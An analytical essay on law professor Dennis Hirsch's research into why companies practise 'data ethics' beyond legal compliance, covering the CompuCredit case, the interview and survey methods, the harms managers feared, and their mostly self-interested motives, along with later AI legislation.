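# Dennis Hirsch on why companies govern AI beyond legal compliance

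## What Hirsch means by data ethics

Dennis Hirsch is a professor of law and of computer science at Ohio State University who studies how companies govern their own use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). From 2017 he led a team that asked managers and their advisers why some companies limit that use when the law doesn't require it. The managers called this work "data ethics"; most companies now call it AI ethics or responsible AI management. *Business Data Ethics* (2024), a short book by Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, is the main account of the research. It describes the harms managers feared, their motives (mostly self-interest) and how they organised the work. The book covers AI and also advanced analytics, meaning machine learning and related methods that find patterns in large data sets and use them to make predictions or decisions about people.

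### The CompuCredit case

The book opens with CompuCredit, an Atlanta company that marketed credit cards to people with poor credit records. According to Hirsch and colleagues, the company compared past customers who had defaulted with those who had not, and found that the defaulters had used their cards far more often at pawnshops, massage parlours and marriage counsellors. CompuCredit then cut the credit limits of current customers who paid for such things. Its full list of these businesses, given in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), also included bars and nightclubs, billiard halls, tyre-retreading shops, personal counsellors and direct-marketing merchants.

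The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sued CompuCredit in June 2008 for deception, not for scoring customers by their purchases. CompuCredit had offered credit lines of up to $3,250 and told new cardholders to use the credit "whenever and wherever you want". It had not adequately told them that some uses, including the cash advances it advertised, could reduce their limit. In some cases, the FTC alleged, the company cut a limit below what the customer already owed and then charged a fee for exceeding it. CompuCredit settled that December without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in credits, mostly reversed fees, and the company had to clearly disclose restrictions on available credit. None of the announced terms barred it from scoring people by where they shopped.

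Hirsch and colleagues incorrectly write that CompuCredit cut risky customers' limits in half. According to the complaint, the company withheld half the credit line from new holders of one card until the fourth month, regardless of what they bought. The cuts based on its scoring model were a separate practice, and the FTC did not say how large they were.

The authors' claim that the scoring itself was legal also has fairly thin support. The FTC did not charge it as a violation, but that is not a ruling that it was legal, and because the case settled, no court examined the model. The authors themselves ask whether people of one race or sex used their cards at these businesses more than others did. If so, fair-lending law might have applied.

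Even if the practice was lawful, there are arguments for and against it. Fewer defaults let a lender offer more cards, at lower rates, to people who would otherwise get no credit, and a lower limit may keep a struggling customer out of deeper debt. But the company penalised people for trying to save their marriages and gave them a reason to stop, which could harm their spouses and children. A commentator for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, thought the listed purchases were plausible signs of financial distress and had no objection to a card company acting on them. Some managers use the term "should we" questions for cases like this, in which a company has the technical means and the legal right to act but must still decide whether to do so.

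### The study

To find out how companies handle these questions, Hirsch recruited two sociologists (Timothy Bartley and Davon Norris), a management scholar (Aravind Chandrasekaran), a computer scientist (Srinivasan Parthasarathy) and a philosopher (Piers Norris Turner). Between September 2017 and March 2019 the team interviewed 23 people, almost all by telephone, for 75 minutes on average. Fourteen worked for companies in fields such as telecommunications, social media, pharmaceuticals and insurance. The other nine worked at law firms, consultancies and think tanks, where they advised companies. The researchers started with people they could reach through their own networks and asked each one to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling.

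A survey followed from November 2019 to January 2020. It went out to 246 member companies from five industry bodies: the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Future of Privacy Forum, the Information Accountability Foundation, and the Software and Information Industry Association. The team received 51 responses, 24 of them complete. The published results come from a core sample of 31 respondents who answered a question about their company's policies on the risks of analytics. About two-fifths worked in information technology, and roughly 30 per cent came from companies with more than 40,000 employees.

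Both methods favour companies that already care about data ethics. A manager with no interest in it is unlikely to be found through referrals, or to work for a company that has joined a privacy think tank. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that their survey gives a more favourable picture than a random sample would have. They also spoke mainly to senior people, so they could not check whether engineers followed the policies their managers described.

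The money came from Ohio State's Program on Data and Governance, which Hirsch directs; a grant from the Risk Institute at the university's business school, where he has been a research fellow; and a gift from Facebook, now Meta. The scandal freshest in participants' minds centred on Facebook. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data on 87 million Facebook users to target election advertising. The authors disclose the gift in their acknowledgements and discuss the scandal throughout the book.

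### Why privacy law falls short

Until recently, a company worried about its use of personal data would have turned to privacy law. U.S. privacy law mostly follows an approach called notice and consent, in which a company tells people what data it collects, gives them some choice, and uses the data only for the purpose it named. If people have agreed, the company can regard its use of the data as legitimate. Interviewees gave four reasons why notice and consent no longer works for advanced analytics.

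Many of the harms do not involve privacy. A model can treat one group worse than another, or deepen inequality, even when every person in the data set agreed to the use of their data, so a company that checks only for consent will miss these harms.

US law was also uneven, with few rules for some sectors, including social media, search engines and data brokers. This gap has since narrowed. California's general consumer privacy act took effect in January 2020, the month the survey closed, and other states have passed similar laws.

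Even where privacy law applies, it generally covers only data that can identify a person. An analyst can strip the names from a set of records and build a predictive model from the patterns in what remains, arguably without coming under the law. The model's predictions still affect people, including people whose records were never in the set.

The remaining difficulty is that a company typically decides what to predict only after it has gathered a large data set from many sources and searched it for correlations. By then it may be several steps away from whoever collected the data and have no practical way to go back and ask people for consent. Even a company that collected the data itself could not have named a purpose it had yet to discover. It could only have asked people to agree to "everything that we possibly ever might want to do", as one interviewee put it, and people learn nothing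 from a request that broad.

In *Data Ethics*, an article for risk managers, Hirsch (2019) points out that people who share ordinary facts cannot know what a company will infer from them. His example is the retailer Target, which worked out from women's purchases which of them were probably pregnant. The shoppers knew that Target had a record of their purchases, but they could not weigh whether to disclose a pregnancy because they did not know they were disclosing one.

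These arguments count against consent as a safeguard more than against law in general, a difference that survey respondents recognized. Most thought that existing law either ignored the risks of analytics or dealt with them unclearly. They rated discrimination as the risk the law covered best, though even there more than 40 per cent found the law ambiguous. At the other extreme, many respondents thought the law did not address job losses from automation at all.

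### Going beyond the law

Hirsch drew his definition of data ethics from these interviews. In an essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which had helped distribute the survey, he wrote that for these companies data ethics "means going beyond legal requirements to reduce risk to individuals and the broader society". He contrasted this with the common assumption that a company doing data ethics must be trying to align its operations with an ethical philosophy. He made the same point in a podcast interview, CyberWire's *The attempted insurrection, Congressional cybersecurity, and data ethics* (2021), where he said companies did not have the likes of Aristotle and Kant in mind. He described their work as "beyond compliance risk mitigation for the algorithmic economy".

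"Beyond compliance" is a term from research on pollution, and Hirsch taught environmental law before he turned to privacy. He and his colleagues rely most on *Social License and Environment Protection* (2002), in which Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton investigated why some firms pollute less than the law allows. They studied 14 mills that made bleached paper pulp in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. Pulp was a hard test because competition was intense, profits were unstable, and firms had trouble winning customers with a greener product. Yet the mills discharged, on average, only 37 per cent of the water pollutants their permits allowed.

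Gunningham and colleagues explained this by arguing that a firm needs three licences. The legal licence consists of the firm's permits and the regulations it must obey. Investors and customers grant the economic licence. The social licence is the acceptance of neighbours, activists and the wider public, and a firm that loses it can expect protests, bad press, lawsuits and eventually stricter rules. "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist," one mill manager told them. Spending on good conduct builds what the researchers call reputation capital, goodwill that a firm can draw on when a tank fails or it needs approval to expand.

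The figure of 37 per cent reflects more than the social licence, because some of the mills' restraint was a margin of safety against breaking the rules by accident. The researchers could not quantify the social pressure each mill faced, so their evidence for its effect is qualitative.

Hirsch and colleagues arrived at this theory by moving back and forth between their interviews and the existing literature, rather than setting out to test it. They chose the social licence because it best fit what they had heard. In their version, a company's "social licence to operate" now also depends on how it treats people when it uses data. Customers, employees, business partners and regulators can all withdraw their acceptance, even if the company is acting within its legal rights.

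The comparison with pulp mills helps only up to a point, because social pressure can't begin until somebody finds out what a company is doing. People who live near a mill can smell it, but CompuCredit's customers could not see the model that was scoring them. The size of a firm matters too. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, which reports interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found generally weak social pressure and a continuing need for ordinary regulation. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) found a similar limit in the trucking industry in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*. Hirsch's sample leans towards large companies, where one would expect a social licence to have the most force.

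### What the definition leaves open

Hirsch's definition is a good description of when a company faces questions of data ethics, but it is much less help in answering them. In the CompuCredit case, "reduce risk" is a reason to cut the credit limit of a customer who seems likely to default, and equally a reason not to discourage that customer from seeing a marriage counsellor. To choose, the company has to make a moral judgement about which harm matters more and who may fairly be made to bear it.

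Hirsch's account is also somewhat ambiguous about whose risk is at stake. In his 2019 article, he described the goal as reducing the chance that analytics will injure people and harm the company. The two harms often go together, since an injury that reaches the newspapers also damages the company. When an injury is likely to stay hidden, the company's own risk gives it much less reason to prevent it.

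Hirsch and colleagues cite a review that found 84 sets of published ethical principles, but they show that the usual principles do not settle the CompuCredit case. Beneficence, or doing good, supports both marriage counselling and wider access to credit. Only three of the fourteen company employees mentioned formal principles when they explained how their firms reached decisions. The other eleven described informal tests, such as the Golden Rule or a sense of what feels right. One company had started to record its past decisions and use them as precedents.

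Hirsch does not think this is good enough. When the CyberWire interviewer asked whether algorithms need something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, he answered, "We absolutely need that." He wants law that draws substantive lines between fair and unfair uses of data. Privacy law has mostly left that judgment to individuals.

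### How the boundary has moved

If data ethics begins where the law stops, its content depends on where and when a company operates. European law was already an example at the time of the interviews. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, lets a company process personal data without consent if the company has a legitimate interest that outweighs the rights of the people concerned. One interviewee saw little difference between this legal test and the weighing of benefits and risks that Americans were calling ethics.

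Since then legislators have made several voluntary practices mandatory. In 2019 employers could choose whether to have an outsider check their recruitment software for bias. New York City now requires an independent bias audit before employers use such tools, and began enforcing the rule in July 2023. In Illinois, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act makes employers answerable for AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal. AI Law Tracker, a website that follows such legislation, lists the amendment as in effect since 1 January 2026.

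The law on manipulation has also changed since Hirsch and colleagues finished their book in August 2023. The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, became law the following year. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or economic situation. The companies in the study had to decide for themselves which of these practices were unacceptable.

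Even job losses, the risk that survey respondents thought the law neglected most, are now subject to a first, modest rule. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers who give official notice of large layoffs have had to state whether AI played a part, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The rule requires only disclosure, so an employer that slows the layoffs or retrains the workers still goes beyond what it requires.

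Colorado shows that the boundary can also shift. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, which placed obligations on developers of AI systems. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reported that the state repealed the law on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189, which has a compliance date of 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as concerned less with the technology and more with the results it produces. Mills wrote that in early October enforcement was on hold after a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the earlier law.

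The detailed rules were still in draft at the end of that month. Colorado's attorney general had said that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. As of early December 2026, a Colorado company that already does what SB 26-189 will require is still practising data ethics in Hirsch's sense, because the requirements don't take effect for a few more weeks.

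## The harms companies reported

At the time of the interviews, companies that spoke publicly about advanced analytics mostly described its benefits. In private, nearly everyone Hirsch and his colleagues interviewed or surveyed agreed that it could also hurt people. The book sorts their concerns into nine harms. In his 2019 article, Hirsch singled out privacy invasion, manipulation and bias. Opacity belongs with these three because it makes them hard to detect or contest.

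### Privacy

A company can invade someone's privacy without collecting anything sensitive, as Target did when it predicted pregnancies from purchases. Researchers at Cambridge University similarly used Facebook "likes" to predict people's gender, sexuality, age, race and political affiliation.

One interviewee described a maker of smart toothbrushes that faced economic pressure to sell its data to insurance companies. An insurer could infer the risk of heart disease from a household's brushing habits. The interviewee worried that this might one day affect whether the household's children could get insurance.

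Interviewees thought some intrusions were much worse than others. They found it merely "creepy" when Facebook worked out which users were Jewish and sent them greetings for the Jewish New Year, but more serious when parents learned from targeted advertising that their teenage children were gay. A company might also refuse someone a job or a loan because of a prediction about their health, which harms the person even if nobody else sees the prediction and even if it is wrong.

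### Bias

US discrimination law recognises two kinds of bias. Disparate treatment means deliberately disadvantaging someone because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others, when the company has no legitimate business need for the rule or could meet that need in a less discriminatory way.

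A company could use analytics for disparate treatment, for example by inferring that an applicant is pregnant and rejecting her. Hirsch and colleagues think disparate impact is more likely, because a model trained on past decisions will repeat any bias in them. Their example is a hiring tool that Amazon built and abandoned.

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the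 programs to ignore particular terms, but could not rule out that the models would find other stand-ins for sex. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Hirsch and his co-authors write that Amazon trained the tool on the résumés of its existing employees, but it used those of past applicants. Hirsch's 2019 article adds that Amazon caught the problem before the tool was in operation, but Dastin's sources said that recruiters did look at its recommendations, without ever relying on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen its results.

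Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon gave up on it. The case is good evidence that models can learn bias from their training data, but weaker evidence that a company will give up a useful tool for the sake of fairness, since this one was not very useful.

Bias seemed to be the interviewees' greatest worry, or close to it. One manager had made it a priority for the company's engineers but said that no amount of testing could rule out a disparate impact.

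### Whether to correct an accurate model

Interviewees found it much harder to decide what to do about a model that accurately reflects an unequal society than to agree that a company should fix a model that is wrong about people.

One interviewee gave two examples. A facial recognition tool had learned to identify people's gender partly by whether they were in a kitchen, because women were more likely to be in one. In the other example, women showed less interest online than men in certain highly paid jobs, and a company had to decide whether to advertise the jobs equally to both. The data scientists said they could build the system either way, but they wanted someone to tell them when a prediction was discriminatory. The interviewee wondered whether they had "some obligation to have the algorithm be less accurate".

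A company has reasons to leave such a model alone. It did not create the inequality, and its customers are paying for good predictions. An engineer who adjusts the data is making a private decision about what society should look like. Adjusting the data may also require the company to consider sex or race, and interviewees were unsure when that was acceptable. A retail manager thought a code for customers' ethnicity might be useful in marketing jeans, because body shapes differ on average between groups.

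The main argument for correction is that a model can help cause the pattern it has found. If a company shows advertisements for well-paid jobs mostly to men, most applicants will be men, and the next round of data will make women look even less interested.

What the model is accurate about also matters. A model that predicts very well who will click on a job advertisement may still be a poor guide to who would do the job well. The kitchen clue may improve the facial recognition tool's average accuracy, but it makes errors more likely for men in kitchens and women elsewhere. Without the clue, the tool might be slightly less accurate on average but more accurate for those people.

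Correcting for bias can make predictions less accurate. Suppose past discrimination has left one group with lower incomes, and income helps predict who will repay a loan. A lender that ignores income to avoid disadvantaging that group will make worse predictions. Disparate-impact law helps when a less discriminatory method would serve the lender's purpose equally well, but it gives less guidance when the fairer method is also less accurate. Hirsch and colleagues do not resolve how to weigh fairness against accuracy, but they observe that managers and data scientists were debating the question without well-developed tools or ethical frameworks.

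### Manipulation

Analytics can also reveal people's weaknesses. Hirsch and colleagues imagine a lender that predicts who has early-stage dementia, before a doctor has diagnosed it, and offers those people predatory loans. They give Cambridge Analytica as a real example.

Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, whose app asked people personality questions and collected data from their profiles and those of their friends. According to the FTC figures in Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app, which also collected data from 50 to 65 million of their friends. The total is well below the often-quoted 87 million. The FTC said users were falsely told that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information.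 Cambridge Analytica used people's likes to infer their personality types, then sent them political advertisements to match.

Hirsch wrote in 2019 that this might even have swayed the 2016 US presidential election, but there is little evidence that it did. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), examined 700 terabytes of material and concluded that Cambridge Analytica had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and that some of the company's staff were concerned about their leaders' public claims of influence. The ICO investigated how the company handled data, not whether its advertisements changed votes. There is strong evidence that Cambridge Analytica obtained the data by deception, but much less that it succeeded in manipulating voters.

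Most companies face a more ordinary version of the problem, since all marketing tries to influence people. The retail manager told marketing teams that they were fine if they knew in their "gut" that they were persuading customers and offering them something of value, but that if it felt like manipulation, they had gone too far and needed to discuss it.

As Hirsch and colleagues point out, this test leaves a lot of room for interpretation. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. A model built to find the most likely buyers could pick out people with dementia without anyone in the marketing team knowing, so nobody would have a gut reaction against it.

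### Opacity

Suppose an employer refuses to promote an employee because a model predicts that she would not succeed in a more senior job. She has no way to find out which data or reasoning led to the prediction, so she can't point out a mistake. With some kinds of machine learning, her employer may not know either.

Hirsch and colleagues accept that people make errors too, but they think algorithmic decisions are harder to inspect and challenge than human ones. This is a difference of degree, because a human manager can also refuse a promotion without giving the real reason.

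One interviewee gave the example of the No Fly List, the US government's list of people barred from boarding aircraft. The interviewee said that travellers could not find out why they were on the list, and that the cause might be a false inference a computer had drawn from earlier inferences. But an agency may know why it listed someone and refuse to say. A more explainable model would not help that traveller, who needs a right to ask for reasons and to appeal.

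### The other harms

The remaining harms are power imbalance, error, displaced workers, pressure to conform and deliberate misuse. A company that can estimate the most each customer would pay can charge that amount, and an insurer that sorts its customers finely enough can undermine the pooling of risk. Errors in marketing mostly annoy people, but a manager whose company worked with the military and police said its greatest risk was that someone would be killed because of its analytics. The same manager feared that driverless cars would put people out of work faster than society could adapt, and doubted that people in the industry felt responsible. Another interviewee expected that people who knew they were constantly watched would start to change their behavior to suit the algorithm and become less creative. Concern about deliberate misuse led one company to debate whether to sell its technology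 to customers with possible ties to the Chinese government, which might use it to identify members of the Uighur minority. An employee at another firm objected to working for a cosmetics manufacturer because, in the employee's view, such companies make women feel bad about how they look.

### Which harms get attention

Hirsch and colleagues surveyed companies on how much attention they paid to seven risks and how well existing law addressed each one. The table shows six of the risks. The seventh was unfairness, meaning predictions that cause undue harm to consumers or employees. Nearly half of respondents said it received a great deal of attention.

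| Risk | Attention from companies | Coverage by law, in respondents' view |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A great deal, said 80 per cent | Mostly ambiguous |
| Bias | A great deal, said nearly half | Clearest of the seven, though often ambiguous |
| Opacity | A great deal, said nearly half | Often none |
| Errors | Slightly less than bias or opacity | Often none |
| Manipulation | Most often "some" | Mostly ambiguous |
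| Worker displacement | Very little; most called it essentially irrelevant | Least of the seven |

These percentages come from at most 31 people, so one answer can move a figure by three points or more. Privacy may also have ranked first partly because privacy think tanks helped distribute the survey. The authors were surprised that manipulation ranked so low, given how prominent the Cambridge Analytica scandal had been.

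The book presents the answers about how much attention each harm got and how far the law covered it in separate chapters, and it does not make the comparison drawn here. If companies use data ethics to fill gaps in the law, they should pay most attention to the harms the law covers least. Opacity and errors fit this idea fairly well. Worker displacement does not, since it had the least legal coverage and also got the least attention. Privacy got by far the most attention, although the law already covered part of it.

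One possible explanation is that companies respond to legal risk as well as to harm. An ambiguous law can lead to a lawsuit in a way that a harm no law addresses does not. A 2023 survey reported in *Responsible AI Management*, by Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz, is consistent with this. Ninety-four per cent of respondents said their companies tracked legal and policy developments that could affect their use of AI, but only 69 per cent said their companies had identified the main ways that use might harm customers or other stakeholders.

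Worker displacement is also unusual because saving labour is often the reason for automating. A company can make a hiring model less biased and still use it to hire people, but it can't keep all its workers without giving up some of the savings from automation. Alternatively, the respondents may have dealt mainly with data and privacy and left redundancies to other departments. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

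### What generative AI added

The interviews and the survey took place before ChatGPT was released. In a preface written in August 2023, Hirsch and colleagues added misinformation, hate speech, fraud and loss of intellectual property to the list. They also noted the OpenAI head's warning that generative AI models could cause human extinction. Most of the original nine harms come from predictions about people, while the additions mostly come from the text and images that models generate. The worry about intellectual property is also partly that developers train models on creators' work without paying for it.

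A more recent survey gives an idea of which risks companies now try to reduce. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes responses from about 500 organisations across industries and regions, gathered between December 2025 and January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the share that considered each risk relevant and the share that was actively reducing it:

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
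|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |
| Worker displacement | 16% | 11% |

McKinsey's sample and questions differ too much from the Ohio State survey's for the two to show a trend. But within McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations working on fairness fell from 29 to 22 per cent in a year, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent. Inaccurate output is a direct problem for the company that relies on it, whereas an unfair model may work well enough for its owner. McKinsey's list of fifteen risks did not include manipulation.

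## The reasons managers gave in interviews

Hirsch and colleagues found six reasons why companies spend money on data ethics when no law requires it. Companies want to protect their reputation, deal with future regulation, keep skilled employees, make faster decisions, gain an advantage over competitors and live up to their values. All but the last are forms of self-interest. When CyberWire asked Hirsch what motivated the companies, he said it was mostly "enlightened self-interest" rather than idealism.

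### Reputation and trust

Interviewees often named reputation and trust among their most important reasons. A company can damage both without breaking the law. One interviewee gave the example of Facebook. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Facebook let advertisers target users who had put the term "Jew Hater" in their profiles. The interviewee thought it didn't matter what the law required, because Facebook did not want people to think it sold advertising based on antisemitism.

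Hirsch told CyberWire that reputation matters especially to companies that depend on personal data, because people who distrust a company may stop sharing their data with it.

Interviewees described how this concern changes decisions. A lawyer tells clients when a plan is legal but will probably lead to "a really crappy New York Times article", then helps them find another way to reach the same goal. Managers at a retailer first check that a project is legal, then ask whether it puts the customer first and suits the brand. Another adviser recalled US intelligence agencies asking a company for the mobile advertising data it sold. The sale would have been legal, but the adviser warned that customers would not expect the government to get their data just because they had seen an advertisement.

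How much a company will spend depends on what it thinks its reputation is worth. One interviewee valued a reputation built over 25 years at billions of dollars and said the company would devote substantial resources to protecting it.

Some companies worried more about their reputation with regulators. They believed that obeying the law was not enough to keep a good relationship with officials, who may watch a company more closely after a scandal. They hoped that showing they behaved responsibly would help them avoid that scrutiny and keep their freedom to use data and move it between countries. Hirsch and colleagues use the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example, saying that it may or may not have involved a legal violation. It is a poor example of harm from lawful conduct, because the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating an earlier order on user privacy, as Hirsch noted in 2019.

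Hirsch told CyberWire that the importance of business partners as an audience had surprised the team. An interviewee whose company sold technology services to other firms said that ordinary people don't read privacy policies, but a business signing a multi-year contract worth millions of dollars reads every word. It can also investigate how the seller handles data and buy from someone else if it dislikes what it finds.

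Scrutiny by business customers partly makes up for the public's inability to see what companies do with data. But a business customer mainly investigates risks to itself, and may not object to a practice that harms consumers if both firms profit from it.

Concern about partners can also spread data ethics from one company to another. One interviewee argued that a single careless supplier could ruin the reputation of everyone who worked with it, so a company should hold its suppliers and partners to ethical standards too.

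### Future regulation

At the time of the interviews, Congress was considering several privacy bills, and the FTC had suggested it might act against companies whose algorithms harmed racial minorities or other protected groups. Interviewees expected new rules on advanced analytics. According to Hirsch and colleagues, companies that invested in data ethics because they expected such rules had up to three aims.

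One reason managers gave was to prevent regulation. If companies show they can control AI's harms themselves, lawmakers may see less need for strict rules. A company can't achieve this alone, because a scandal at a competitor could still lead to a new law. Competitors that spend nothing also benefit if no law is passed. Preventing regulation is therefore a better reason to support standards for a whole industry than to pay for one company's own programme. A consultant who advised many businesses said a smart business would argue for self-regulation, or for rules run jointly with government, to prevent "badly written" laws.

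Other companies thought regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it. They worried that lawmakers who did not understand their business would write rules the companies could not follow. A company that had already developed ways to reduce harm could offer them as a model, and if lawmakers adopted the model, the company would have little to change.

The remaining aim was to be ready for new laws before competitors were. A company that already has safeguards in its systems can adapt more cheaply than one that starts when a law passes. This gives it a reason to act even if nobody else does, but it has to guess correctly what the law will require. That can be hard, as when Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect.

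Preparing for a law and trying to prevent it can be conflicting aims. A company that has prepared well may gain from a strict law, since its competitors will have to spend more to catch up. Companies with either aim may have similar data ethics programmes, so the existence of a programme is not enough to tell which aim a company has.

Even the consultant who described these aims thought that companies acting on them were exceptions. The consultant said that many organisations "just don't want to invest in something unless they have to".

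### Scarce employees

Companies spent money on data ethics partly to recruit and keep staff, because data scientists were in very high demand when the team did its research. An interviewee at a Silicon Valley company said that technology firms compete for talent as well as customers, and that a firm without the best engineers won't have the best product. Many of these engineers were in their twenties, came from elite universities and cared about privacy and civil liberties. They could leave a company or turn down a job there if they found its use of data offensive.

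Hirsch gives the example of Google's response to employees who objected to some of its contracts with the US Department of Defense. The best known was Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract after thousands of employees protested.

Maven shows that skilled employees can make a company give up legal and profitable work. But Google's employees protested openly and together, whereas the interviewee was worried about engineers leaving one by one. Google also acted only after the protest, while a data ethics programme is meant to identify such objections before a company signs the contract. The protesters objected to military use of their work, which is not among the seven risks in the Ohio State survey, so employees may care about harms that a company's data ethics programme doesn't cover.

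The motive also depends on the labour market. Engineers have more influence when they can easily find another job, and employees who are easy to replace may have very little, however strongly they object.

### Faster decisions

Some companies limited how they used analytics because they wanted to use it more. The consultant who spoke about regulation explained this with the term "reticence risk", the value a company loses when it doesn't use data because it can't decide whether the use is acceptable.

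In the consultant's account, someone proposes a project, but nobody is sure whether the company can legally use the data, or whether it should. The company has no agreed way to decide, so everyone offers an opinion and "the risk voices always win". The consultant said that some organisations end up using only 30 or 40 per cent of their data, or of its value.

Clear limits can help because they also show employees what is allowed. Once a company has decided which uses are unacceptable and who settles doubtful cases, its staff can go ahead with other projects without repeating the same argument each time. A manager at a health-care company said that when a proposal resembled one the company had already reviewed, reviewers could follow the earlier decision and keep the project moving.

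Reticence can also harm the public. Another interviewee said that researchers could have predicted the spread of Ebola more accurately if mobile phone companies had shared their data. The companies feared privacy problems, and an epidemiologist had argued against sharing because someone might identify individuals from the data. This may have been excessive caution or a reasonable judgement about a real risk. A good decision process would help a company tell the difference, but sometimes the company would still be right not to share.

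The size of the loss is uncertain. The consultant did not explain the figure of 30 or 40 per cent. Hirsch and colleagues also cite an estimate by Barua, Mani and Mukherjee (2010) that making data slightly more usable could raise a typical large US company's revenue by $2.01 billion a year. But data can be hard to use for many reasons unrelated to ethics, such as poor organisation.

This motive could also weaken the protection that data ethics is supposed to provide. If a company sets up a review process to get more projects approved, it may judge the reviewers by how many they approve. The ethics lead at a large technology company said its review group discussed each project until everyone was comfortable with it, and that this "always happens". The group may have improved many projects, but its lead's account suggests it rarely rejected one. Other companies gave their committees the power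 to cancel projects.

### Competitive advantage

A "surprisingly large number" of interviewees said data ethics helped their companies compete. Some meant that a good reputation attracts customers as well as preventing losses. Others thought checking a project for possible harm improved the product. One manager said colleagues who went through these checks sometimes noticed problems that had little to do with ethics but would have annoyed customers.

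The technology company's ethics lead used this argument to win cooperation. Product teams became defensive when they heard "ethics review" and wondered whether they had done something wrong. The ethics lead therefore offered to help improve the product, and asked how the team was doing things and what might be sensitive. Elsewhere in the interview, the ethics lead said "the trick" was getting colleagues to consider ethical questions without calling them that.

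Another manager's chief executive told her to take the word "compliance" out of her job title because the job was about customer trust. Before this, business teams had only wanted to get their projects past her. When she began to talk about whether customers trusted the company, the teams saw how her work could help them, and she said they went much further to protect privacy as a result.

It is less clear that data ethics makes companies more profitable. Hirsch and colleagues quote a 2016 report in which the consultancy PwC said several studies had confirmed that ethical companies outperform others in revenue and profit. Even if ethical companies do perform better, the reason may be that profitable companies have more money to spend on ethics. Hirsch and colleagues conclude only that some managers believe in the advantage and use it to explain their work.

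### Company values

Several interviewees felt strongly that their companies also acted on principle. One described a "values-based company" that worked hard to look after its customers' and employees' information, and insisted that this was not a marketing pitch. In Hirsch's 2019 account, managers who gave this reason were especially concerned about discrimination, and saw data ethics as a way to keep their companies from discriminating by accident.

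Interviewees often traced these values to a chief executive. One executive thought it was "profoundly wrong" that some very large data companies had done almost nothing to help society with their data. Another interviewee credited a strong chief executive and an even stronger general counsel, the company's top lawyer, with a culture of doing more than the law required. A leader who cares about an issue can approve spending on it without first showing that it will pay. Hirsch and his coauthors add that private companies have more freedom to do this.

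A company's values may not last if they depend on one person. The interviewee who praised the chief executive and general counsel also said that the company's philosophy had since changed. Both comments come from the book's chapter on using analytics for the public good, such as planning evacuations or tracking disease, so they are less direct evidence of why a company would limit a profitable use of data.

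Values and self-interest were also hard to separate within a single company. The manager whose chief executive condemned the large data companies had also won over business teams by talking about customer trust. Hirsch and colleagues leave open whether most companies would act on moral values if doing so did not also serve their interests.

### What the informal tests suggest

Most of the company employees described informal tests, which offer some indirect evidence about motives because many of them concern how other people would react. One manager asked whether colleagues found a project "creepy". Another asked engineers whether their grandmother would have expected the company to use her data that way. At a third company, some people used a "newspaper test", and the general rule was to imagine spending an hour explaining the project to someone it affected, and not to go ahead if there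 was any chance that the person would object.

Hirsch and colleagues think these informal tests suit companies that mainly want to be trusted. Such a company needs to know what customers and regulators expect, and it can't learn this from a general principle such as "justice" or "autonomy". Hirsch and colleagues suggest this may be the main reason companies chose the tests.

They also give more practical reasons, which would apply whatever a company's motives. Abstract principles can lead to long arguments, and few employees have any training in ethics. One Silicon Valley company tried to turn its principles into a reusable set of questions and gave up when the list reached 34 pages.

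Some of the tests fit moral motives at least as well as concern for reputation. A privacy officer asked, "Would I want this to happen to my kid?" The manager who used the "creepy" test also asked whether people would want to live in the world a project would create. Both questions apply even if the public never learns about the project. The newspaper test is much better evidence of concern for reputation, because it assumes the public will find out.

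### How much the interviews can show

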